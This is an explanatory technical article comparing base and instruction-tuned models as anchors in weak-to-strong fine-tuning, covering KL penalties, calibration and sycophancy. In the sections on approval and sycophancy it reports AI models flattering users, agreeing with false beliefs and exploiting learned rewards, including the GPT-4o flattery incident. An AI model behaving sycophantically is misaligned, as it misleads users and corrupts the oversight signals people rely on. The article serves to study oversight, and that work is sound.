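# Base models versus instruction-tuned models as the anchor for weak-to-strong fine-tuning

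## What is an anchor in weak-to-strong fine-tuning, and how do base and instruction-tuned models differ?

Weak-to-strong fine-tuning trains a capable language model on labels from a less capable source. Researchers expect that as AI systems improve, people will increasingly have to supervise models whose work they cannot reliably check, and they use this method to study that problem. In the experiments, a small model usually stands in for the human supervisor. Many of its labels are wrong, and the strong model has to learn the task from them without also learning the mistakes.

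One safeguard is an anchor, an earlier model whose beliefs the student has to stay near during training. A model's beliefs here are the probabilities it gives to possible answers. The two main candidates are a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model (tuned model for short), which is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of.

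### The weak-to-strong experiment

The set-up comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. The researchers take a task with known answers and fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of the data. The supervisor then labels the other half, and a much larger model, the strong student, trains on those labels alone. For comparison, a second copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best the student could have done with a perfect supervisor.

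The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

In a side experiment on images, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. A student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 60.7%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 63.7%. The student recovered 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 58%. A PGR of 0% means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means that it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. PGR can become extreme when the supervisor is nearly as accurate as the student trained on correct labels, because it is calculated by dividing by the gap between them. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports one PGR of 1,537.5%.

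The set-up is still in use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a contest using it, in which two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 and a team of AI agents reached 0.97.

Burns and colleagues argue that a strong student can outperform its weaker supervisor because it has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. But the student could learn either to give the right answer or to predict what the supervisor would say. Both rules match the labels where the supervisor is right, but only the second matches them where it is wrong. With unlimited data, a student that fitted its labels perfectly would copy its supervisor and have a PGR of 0.

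Burns and colleagues found signs that students copy their supervisor's errors. Students often agreed with the supervisor at a higher rate than the supervisor was right, so they must have repeated some of its mistakes. On one task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students far stronger than their supervisor often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. The researchers expect copying to be a greater danger with human supervisors, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say.

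An anchor is meant to steer the student towards correct answers. If the anchor gives a low probability to the supervisor's wrong answer, training penalizes the student for adopting that answer. This protection fails when the anchor and the supervisor make the same mistake, and when only the anchor is wrong, it holds the student back from a correct label. A good anchor must therefore be accurate, and its remaining errors should differ from the supervisor's.

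### Four forms of anchor

A model's starting weights already act as an anchor because fine-tuning changes them in small steps, but how strongly they constrain the model depends on the training method. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, describes a visual navigation task in which researchers changed the rules between training and testing. Training a model to imitate examples cut its accuracy under the new rules from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts, raised it to 91.8%. Other work that Lambert cites found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model. Weak-to-strong students mostly learn by imitation, so their starting weights probably constrain them rather weakly.

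**A reference model in a KL penalty.** Here the developer keeps a frozen copy of the anchor, called the reference model, and subtracts a cost from the student's reward as the two drift apart:

$$\text{reward} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

The KL term is the log of the student's probability minus the log of the reference model's, averaged over text that the student generates. If the student gives an answer a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.4, the difference for that answer is log 2, or about 0.69. The coefficient λ sets how strongly training penalizes the student for moving away from the reference model.

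Lambert notes that several recent recipes for training AI agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty. This is partly because they rely on rewards that a program can check, which a model is much less likely to exploit than a reward learned from human preferences. Weak labels look more like learned rewards, so these recipes give little reason not to anchor a weak-to-strong student.

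An anchor can be **one endpoint of a weight average**. After training, the developer can average each of the student's weights with the corresponding weight in the anchor, which moves the student part of the way back to the anchor. This works only if the two models have the same architecture. Le and colleagues compared averaging with their own method, which penalises changes in the student's internal activations. Averaging improved the student's performance on datasets it had not trained on, but by less than the penalty did.

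The anchor can also supply part of the training label. In the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, the student trains towards a weighted average of the weak label and its own current prediction, with the prediction rounded to yes or no. The student's prediction is the anchor here, so the anchor changes as the student learns. Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the student's prediction rounds to "no", and that prediction has a weight of 0.75. The target for "yes" is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so the student trains towards "no".

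A frozen model can also serve as an anchor. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the technical account of Anthropic's contest, describes a method called EM Posterior, which measures how strongly a frozen base model favors one answer over the other, using several phrasings of the question and both orders of the answers. It then estimates how often the weak teacher errs on each kind of example and combines the two sources by Bayes' rule. Where the teacher seems unreliable, the new label relies on the base model's preference. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) chooses between two sources of labels for each example instead of combining them, based on whether the strong model seems able to answer the question.

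*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) treats the problem as statistical regression and finds that the errors do not generally cancel out when a biased source is mixed with biased weak labels, so the mixture does not generally lead to the truth, however much data there is.

The starting model and the anchor are separate choices. A developer might start from a tuned model, because it already follows instructions, and still use the base model as the reference in a KL penalty. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) builds a new anchor in each round by interpolating between the current student and a fixed reference model other than the starting model.

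Often, though, one model fills both roles without anyone remarking on it. Le and colleagues start their student and their frozen reference from the same weights and call the reference "pretrained". In half of their experiments, it is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. Their method may work as well or better with a base model, but they did not compare the two.

### How a released model is made

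Base and instruction-tuned models differ in their training history. Most developers publish little of that history, but the Allen Institute for AI's report *Olmo 3* (2025), by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, documents every stage of training for a family of open models.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Olmo 3 learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, including web pages and academic papers. This stage produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given a quiz question, it may well produce another one.

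Next comes mid-training, which *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) describes as an intermediate stage that prepares the model for post-training. Olmo 3 was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by a shorter stage on long documents. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the mid-training mix. The resulting model is still called a base model because it has only been trained to predict text, but some of that text showed it how an assistant behaves, so a modern base model is somewhat less raw than the name suggests. Base models are also not always available. The developer of Qwen 3 32B, a popular open model, never released its base version.

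Post-training turns the base model into a tuned one. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. In this stage, the smaller of the Olmo 3 reasoning models was trained on about 2.3 million examples. Other AI models generated most of the responses, and the team kept code solutions only if they passed automatic tests.

The next stage is preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses, one better than the other, to teach the model to favour the better kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model to predict which response people will prefer, then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Olmo 3 uses, learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.

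The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as arithmetic or coding. In practice, this stage can also include other tasks. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning covers general chat, where no program can determine which reply is better.

Human approval influences a model almost entirely in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how. People or existing models write the ideal responses for SFT. During reinforcement learning, the company scores responses on several criteria, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. Before release, a small group of users tries the new model and the company looks at their ratings.

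In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but trial users liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

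Checkable rewards depend less on human approval than any other part of post-training, so a tuned model has been rewarded partly for being right and partly for being liked. A base model learns from text in which people write falsehoods and flatter each other, but no rater has scored its answers.

### Calibration and sycophancy

Two properties matter most in comparing the candidates. The first is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) sets out. It sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins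 more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If 45 of the first group are right (75%) and 24 of the second (60%), the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Calibration matters because an anchor's influence grows with its confidence. An anchor that is 99% confident in a wrong answer will override a correct weak label, whereas a less confident anchor would not. Instruction tuning seems to improve accuracy but worsen calibration. Across six pairs of models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that it raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. But in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for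 Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), five of eight tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models and three were better.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of what is true, or of what the model would otherwise say. For example, a sycophantic model might correctly answer 56 to "What is 7 times 8?", then switch to 54 when the user says it looks more like 54. This is a problem in an anchor. If raters rewarded a model for agreeing with their mistakes, it may now share those mistakes, and weak-to-strong experiments are meant to model a situation in which people much like those raters supply the weak labels.

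The instruction-tuned model is usually more accurate than the base model and much easier to get answers from, but it gained these advantages partly through training that rewarded it for pleasing people who could be wrong. That training may make it a better anchor, or it may introduce the errors that the anchor is supposed to keep out of the student.

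## How could a bias in the anchor reach the student?

An anchor's errors reach the student through the training objective, and how much of an error gets through depends on how the objective combines the anchor with the weak labels. The two standard ways to combine them both have exact solutions for an idealised student, one that can output whatever probabilities optimise the objective on each question.

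### Multiplying or averaging

Write $p$ for the student's probability for an answer, $a$ for the anchor's and $w$ for the weak label's. The first method rewards the student for favouring answers that the weak label makes likely, and charges it the KL penalty for moving away from the anchor:

$$\max_p \;\; \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log w] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, a)$$

The penalty is itself an average of $\log p - \log a$ over the student's answers, so the two terms merge into one:

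$$-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[\log p - \log (a \, w^{1/\lambda})\bigr]$$

Apart from a constant, this is minus λ times the KL divergence between the student and the product $a\,w^{1/\lambda}$, rescaled to sum to 1. A KL divergence is zero when its two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best student is

$$p \propto a \times w^{1/\lambda}$$

For a yes-or-no question the rule is easier to use in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Under the product rule they simply add:

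$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \text{log-odds}(a) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{log-odds}(w)$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets formulas of this kind as Bayes' rule. The anchor is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the student is the posterior. Setting λ = 1 counts the weak label once, as evidence independent of the anchor, and setting λ = 0.5 counts the same label twice.

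The second method trains the student on the weak labels with ordinary cross-entropy and reverses the direction of the KL penalty:

$$\min_p \;\; -\sum_y w(y) \log p(y) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(a \,\|\, p)$$

Only the part $-\sum_y \,[w(y) + \lambda a(y)] \log p(y)$ depends on the student, and it is smallest when the student is a weighted average of the two sources:

$$p = \frac{w + \lambda a}{1 + \lambda}$$

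This rule is older than weak-to-strong research. *Conditional Teacher-Student Learning* (2019) describes a version that trains a student on a weighted sum of the correct label and a teacher model's probabilities, because the teacher is sometimes wrong. Developers had to find the weight by trial and error even though the label was known to be correct, whereas in weak-to-strong training either source can be wrong.

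The two rules behave differently when the sources disagree. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) compares the product to a logical AND, which keeps answers that are plausible under both sources, and the average to a logical OR, which keeps answers that are plausible under either. Suppose the weak label gives three answers probabilities of 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01, and the anchor gives them 0.01, 0.40 and 0.59. With λ = 1, the average is 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, while the product gives the middle answer 0.93, although neither source ranked it first. This helps if the middle answer is a sensible compromise, but does harm if it is a misconception that is plausible under both sources.

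The two rules also differ when the supervisor is unsure. If the weak label is 0.5, its log-odds are 0, so under the product rule the student keeps the anchor's probability. Under the averaging rule with λ = 1, the student moves halfway from the anchor's probability to 0.5. The theory in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) similarly indicates that, more generally, reverse cross-entropy, the label term in the product rule, is less sensitive to the supervisor's uncertainty than ordinary cross-entropy is.

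Practitioners often combine the two methods. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* describes the natural baseline as ordinary cross-entropy on the labels plus the first method's KL penalty. The solution to this combined objective has no simple formula, but it is easy to compute numerically for a single question.

### Two false claims

Take two claims that are both false, and suppose the anchor and the weak label each give a probability that the claim is true. On claim A, the weak supervisor is wrong and says 0.7. The base model says 0.30 and the tuned model says 0.02, so both are right and the tuned model is much surer. On claim B, the weak supervisor is right and says 0.3. The base model says 0.55, which is slightly wrong, and the tuned model says 0.98, which is badly wrong. With λ = 1, the student ends up with these beliefs:

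| Claim and anchor | Weak label | Anchor | Student, product rule | Student, averaging rule | Student, mixed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, base | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| A, tuned | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| B, base | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| B, tuned | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The tuned anchor's confidence overrides the supervisor's wrong label on claim A, but it also blocks the correct label on claim B. With the base anchor, the student remains uncertain about claim A, but the supervisor can correct the mistake on claim B.

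Under the product rule, no value of λ makes the student right about both claims with the tuned anchor, whereas any value between 1 and 4.2 does with the base anchor. Lowering λ gives the labels more weight, and with the tuned anchor the student gets claim B right once λ falls below about 0.22. At λ = 0.2, its belief in claim B is 0.41, but its belief in claim A has risen to 0.59, so it has picked up the supervisor's mistake.

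These numbers are invented, and they favor the base model, whose only error is mild. A tuned anchor that assigned 0.02 to both claims would easily beat it. The example shows only that the comparison depends on how often the tuned model is confidently wrong on questions that the weak supervisor gets right.

Averaging limits the damage a biased anchor can do. If the tuned anchor's belief in claim B rises from 0.98 to 0.9999, the student's belief rises only from 0.64 to 0.65 under the averaging rule. Under the product rule it rises from 0.95 to 0.9998, and λ would have to fall below 0.1 for the label to outweigh the anchor. But averaging also limits the benefit of a good anchor. On claim A, the student gains much less from the tuned model's correct belief than it does under the product rule.

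The product rule most strongly suppresses answers to which the anchor gives almost no probability. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, point out that as this probability approaches zero, the KL penalty for giving the answer grows without limit and eventually outweighs any reward. The student also rarely produces the answer during training, so it has few chances to learn that the answer is good. They tested this by aligning small language models either before or after distillation, a form of compression that tends to drop rare behaviours. Models that were distilled first, with the compressed model then used as the anchor, earned substantially lower reward than models that were aligned first. Because the study compared compressed and uncompressed models, it bears on base and tuned anchors only to the extent that tuning also pushes the probability of some correct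 answers towards zero.

Related evidence comes from preference tuning, where the reference model is also an anchor. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO rarely reverses the order in which the reference model ranks two responses, even when raters prefer the lower-ranked one. The DPO loss depends on how far the model has moved relative to the reference, so it can become small before the ranking changes. For example, the reference model might give the wrong response 49 times the probability of the right one. With a DPO penalty coefficient of 1, a student that cuts this ratio to about 2.4 has reduced its loss from 0.69 to 0.05, but it still ranks the wrong response higher.

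On questions where the right answer is a probability, a biased anchor would distort the student even if the labels were perfect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove that the KL penalty passes on a reference model's bias even when the reward represents human preferences exactly, and that other common divergence measures do not fix this. If people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30% and the anchor says 90% to 10%, the product rule with λ = 1 gives a student that says 95% to 5%. Their remedy is to replace the penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, which makes the student match the reward model. In experiments with two small models, this brought the tuned model 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences on their measure. Applied to weak labels, the same remedy would produce a perfect copy of the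 weak supervisor and lose the benefit of the anchor, which is that it biases the student away from those labels.

The moving anchor in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* has the same problem. Unlike a fixed anchor, it doesn't keep pulling against the new task after the student has learned it, but each round it blends the student with a model already trained on the labels alone. In two experiments with good labels, ordinary fine-tuning lost more than 53% of performance on other tasks, and the moving anchor cut that loss to under 5%. The paper also proves that if every round reaches its target, the student converges on the model trained on the labels alone. With a half-and-half blend, at most about 3% of the original KL distance to that model remains after five rounds. In weak-to-strong training, that model is a student trained with no anchor, so the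 developer would have to stop early.

### Errors of scale and errors of direction

The tuned anchor in the example has two kinds of error that need different treatment. The first is an error of scale. If a model's log-odds are $k$ times too large on every question, it picks the same answers as a well-calibrated model but is too confident in them. Dividing its log-odds by $k$, a correction known as temperature scaling, removes the error completely.

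Adjusting λ can correct which answers the student chooses, but not the overconfidence it inherits from the anchor. If the developer divides λ by $k$, the label's contribution grows by the same factor as the anchor's, so the student chooses the same answers as it would with a well-calibrated anchor. However, its log-odds are still $k$ times too large.

An error of direction is a lean towards particular answers, such as those that people like to hear. It shifts the log-odds instead of scaling them. If the evidence supports log-odds of −1 for a false but flattering claim and the lean adds 3, the model's log-odds are +2, a probability of 0.88. A temperature of 4 reduces this probability to 0.62, but no temperature brings it below 0.5, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number cannot change their sign. Lowering λ can outweigh the lean, but only by giving the supervisor more weight on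 every question, including those where the anchor was right and the supervisor was wrong.

The two-claim example contains some of each. A temperature of 4.6 brings the tuned model's belief in claim A from 0.02 back to 0.30, the base model's figure. The same temperature brings its belief in claim B from 0.98 to 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the base model. No single temperature can remove this remaining difference of 0.65 in log-odds without losing the match on claim A. If the lean were the same on every question, as with a model that answers "true" too often, the developer could estimate it from a few questions with known answers and subtract it. A lean that varies with the content of the claim is much harder to subtract, because someone first has to know which answers please people.

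Instruction tuning tends to make models overconfident. To the extent that this is an error of scale, it is a weak argument against a tuned anchor, because temperature scaling can correct it with little compute and a modest set of correct answers. The stronger argument is about the direction of the bias, and it depends on what post-training adds to a base model.

### What approval adds to a base model

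Preference tuning uses the same kind of objective as the product rule. The developer maximises a reward for approval and charges a KL penalty for leaving the earlier model. If that earlier model is the base model and the optimisation is perfect, the result is

$$\text{tuned} \propto \text{base} \times \exp(\text{approval reward}/\beta)$$

where β is the penalty coefficient that the developer used. Chen and colleagues derive the version for two responses. If a proportion α of raters prefer the first, the tuned model's odds are

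$$\text{tuned odds} = \text{base odds} \times \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is the student's formula with the raters in place of the weak supervisor and β in place of λ. In the idealised case, a tuned model is therefore a student anchored to the base model, and the two candidate anchors differ only by the term for the raters' approval.

If the anchor is the tuned model and the weak labels come from people who share the raters' judgements, the labels and the approval term are the same evidence, and the student counts it twice. Suppose 60% of people would accept a certain false claim, so that the odds from approval are 1.5, and the base model gives the claim a probability of 0.4. With β = 0.25, preference tuning multiplies the base model's odds by 1.5⁴, which raises the probability to 0.77. Training on weak labels of 0.6 with λ = 1 multiplies the odds by 1.5 again,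 which raises the student's probability to 0.84. A student anchored to the base model counts the evidence only once and gives the claim a probability of 0.50.

The algebra also gives an exact equivalence. When labels and approval coincide, anchoring to the tuned model with penalty λ has the same effect as anchoring to the base model with a smaller penalty λ′:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda'} = \frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

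In the example, the developer thinks the anchor constrains the student with a penalty of 1, but the penalty that keeps the student close to the base model, λ′, is only 0.2.

How much this matters depends on the source of the labels. Counting the same evidence twice always makes the student overconfident, but it makes the student wrong only where the raters' shared judgement is wrong and the base model would otherwise have outweighed it. In most weak-to-strong experiments the labels come from a small supervisor model, whose mistakes need not resemble those of human raters, so the double-counting could be slight. It should be worse when people supply the labels. On a task such as predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, approval is the right answer by definition, so the approval term is real information about the task.

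The formula itself is hard to dispute. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that under mild conditions any model is a reward-tuned version of any other, with the log of the ratio of their probabilities as the reward. What can be disputed is the description of that reward as approval. In a real tuned model it includes at least three other things:

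- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Cha and Cho note that developers almost always use the SFT model, not the base model, as the reference in RLHF. The difference between a released model and its base therefore includes whatever SFT taught, from the format of an answer to facts and habits of style.
- **Checkable rewards.** These add a term for correctness, which is a good reason to want a tuned anchor.
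- **The reward model's own origins.** Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and Christian and colleagues find that it keeps some of that model's leanings. If it was built from the same base model, the tuned model counts the base model's leanings a second time.

Optimisation is also far from perfect. Chen and colleagues calculated how often an ideally tuned model would rank the preferred response first, and found that four released models fell short of this by 19 to 59 percentage points. A real tuned model may therefore reflect the raters' approval much less than the formula predicts, or reflect it unevenly. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the target, and the double-counting argument concerns only the target.

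Similar reservations apply to the student. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training at a chosen distance from the starting model. The formulas also treat each question separately, while a real network generalises from one question to another. In simulations, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) found that a student with a good enough starting point quickly overtook its supervisor, while one with a poor starting point never did. With prolonged fine-tuning, the successful student then fitted the supervisor's systematic errors and lost its advantage. So when the starting weights are the only anchor, their influence fades as training goes on, whereas the formulas describe a penalty that stays in force.

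### When preference tuning amplifies sycophancy

Approval is harmless if people approve of correct answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it isn't. They start from the same idealised formula and consider prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. Each possible response either agrees with the belief or corrects it. Tuning multiplies the probability of each response by its weight, exp(reward/β), so what matters is whether agreeing responses have a larger average weight than correcting ones. If the original model agrees with probability $q$, and the average weights are $m_1$ for agreement and $m_0$ for correction, then

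$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{q(1-q)(m_1 - m_0)}{q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0}$$

Sycophancy increases exactly when $m_1$, the average weight of agreeing responses, is larger than $m_0$, the average weight of the other responses. If $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, a model that originally agreed 20% of the time will agree 33% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2% of the time. The increase contains the factor $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the original rate of agreement, so approval increases sycophancy most where the original model was unsure. An anchor is also easiest to corrupt on those questions.

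Under light tuning, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards, and Shapira and colleagues trace any gap between those averages to the people who compared the responses. Agreement can have the lower average reward even if raters usually prefer it, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Under strong tuning, a few responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the effect.

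To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, they took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several answers from an SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Taking more samples increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The SFT model also became more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning.

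The result is weaker evidence against tuned anchors than the paper's title suggests, because the correction won more approval on most of the prompts. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge a possible confounder. They used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses, so the reward models may partly have been responding to a warmer or more assertive style. The "base" model in their experiment had also already been through SFT, so the experiment isolates the effect of rewards and preference tuning and provides little evidence about how a raw base model would compare.

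Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that picks the model closest to the fully tuned one among all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the original did. The correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. Where the penalty is needed, its size is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$. In the example above, this brings agreement back from 33% to 20% and keeps the relative probabilities that tuning gave the correcting responses. The corrected model would be an attractive anchor because it would keep most of what post-training taught and be no more sycophantic than the original. But Shapira and colleagues only proved that the correction is optimal, and did not train a model with it. The correction also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and it does not remove any sycophancy the original model already had.

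### Bias that needs a cue

The sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues analyse depends on what the user believes. A model with this bias might agree with one user that a claim is true and with another that it is false. Many weak-to-strong tasks ask whether a statement is true or which of two answers is correct, without giving the anchor anyone's opinion to agree with. On such tasks, a tuned model could be a good anchor even if it is highly sycophantic in conversation.

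The protection disappears when the input contains a cue. Conversations between users and chatbots are full of opinions, so an anchor that judges chatbot replies is likely to see such cues. A developer could also introduce one by accident, for instance by showing the anchor the weak label and asking whether it is right. An anchor that defers to suggestions would then tend to confirm the errors it is supposed to catch.

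A standing lean is present whether or not anyone states an opinion. Christian and colleagues had reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. A model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten reward models, those built on Llama consistently favoured words about individual achievement more than those built on Gemma did, and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The pretrained models they were built on showed the same difference. A base anchor therefore has standing leans too, and choosing one avoids only those that post-training adds.

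Training on human approval could also give the anchor persistent biases. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer responses that match their own beliefs, and expect this preference to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They offer this as a conjecture about sycophancy, but such a preference would also reward answers that repeat a popular misconception, even when the prompt expresses no opinion. Human supervisors who shared the misconception would then write it into the weak labels too, which would be the worst case of the double-counting problem.

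Standing leans are also harder to detect than biases that need a cue. A developer can test for a cued bias by asking the same question with and without a stated opinion and comparing the answers. This test misses a standing lean because the lean affects both answers equally. The developer could instead compare the model's answer to the plain question with the base model's, but a difference could mean that post-training taught the model either to please people or to give the right answer.

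## How much calibration does post-training cost, and can the base model restore it?

Researchers first studied the calibration of language models mostly on multiple-choice questions, where a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the letter of its answer. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that these probabilities often matched the models' accuracy. A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was less well calibrated after post-training than before.

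Developers have rarely published the comparison since. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in any of nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3. Current evidence therefore comes mainly from outside researchers, who need both the base and post-trained versions of a model and so use open-weight model families.

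### The size of the loss

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested the base and tuned versions of eight models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question. Four of the pairs show the range:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
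| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The tuned Gemma-3-27B is right 48% of the time with a calibration error of 0.48, so its average confidence must be about 96%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, tuning raised the Gemma models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90%, while the accuracy of the two largest changed by about one percentage point.

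Such a model would be hard to correct if used as an anchor. Under the product rule with λ = 1, if the anchor gives its answer 96% probability, a weak label can change that answer only by favouring a rival by at least 24 to 1, and this anchor is wrong about half the time.

The loss of calibration varies a good deal between developers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found the same order on MMLU, an older and easier test. Tuning raised the error of Llama 3.1 70B only from 0.06 to 0.08, but raised that of Gemma 3 4B from 0.06 to 0.38. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, because they cover the model's confidence in all four options, not just the one it chose. Most of the calibration loss remained when the study ran the tuned models without the chat format, as if they were base models. Adding the format raised the error by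 only another 0.03 on average. Prompting a tuned anchor with plain text would therefore recover little of the lost calibration.

Tuning can also raise accuracy on some tasks. Hu and colleagues found that it raised Gemma-3-27B's accuracy from 25% to 63% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. A developer who avoids the tuned model because it is overconfident also gives up that gain.

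*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration after each stage of post-training in Olmo 2, an open model family whose developer released a checkpoint for each stage. On TriviaQA, a set of free-form quiz questions, the 7B model had an ECE of 0.16 after SFT, 0.20 after DPO and 0.21 after the final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The base model was well calibrated, so most of the calibration loss occurred during SFT, before any training on preferences. This is one small model on one set of questions, but it counts against treating overconfidence as a symptom of training on approval, so a tuned model could be badly overconfident without leaning towards what people like to hear.

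### Why tuning makes models overconfident

Nobody trains a base model to be calibrated, so it isn't obvious why it should be. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) trace its calibration to the training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions where it is right 60% of the time. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, the model's average cross-entropy loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn, which is plausible, but they have only partial proofs of it.

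A reward for correct answers has a different optimum. Suppose the model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right and a rival answer has a 40% chance. A model that always gives its best guess earns an average reward of 0.6, while one that gives the two answers in proportion to their chances earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The reward therefore pushes the probability the model assigns to its best guess towards 100%, however uncertain that guess is.

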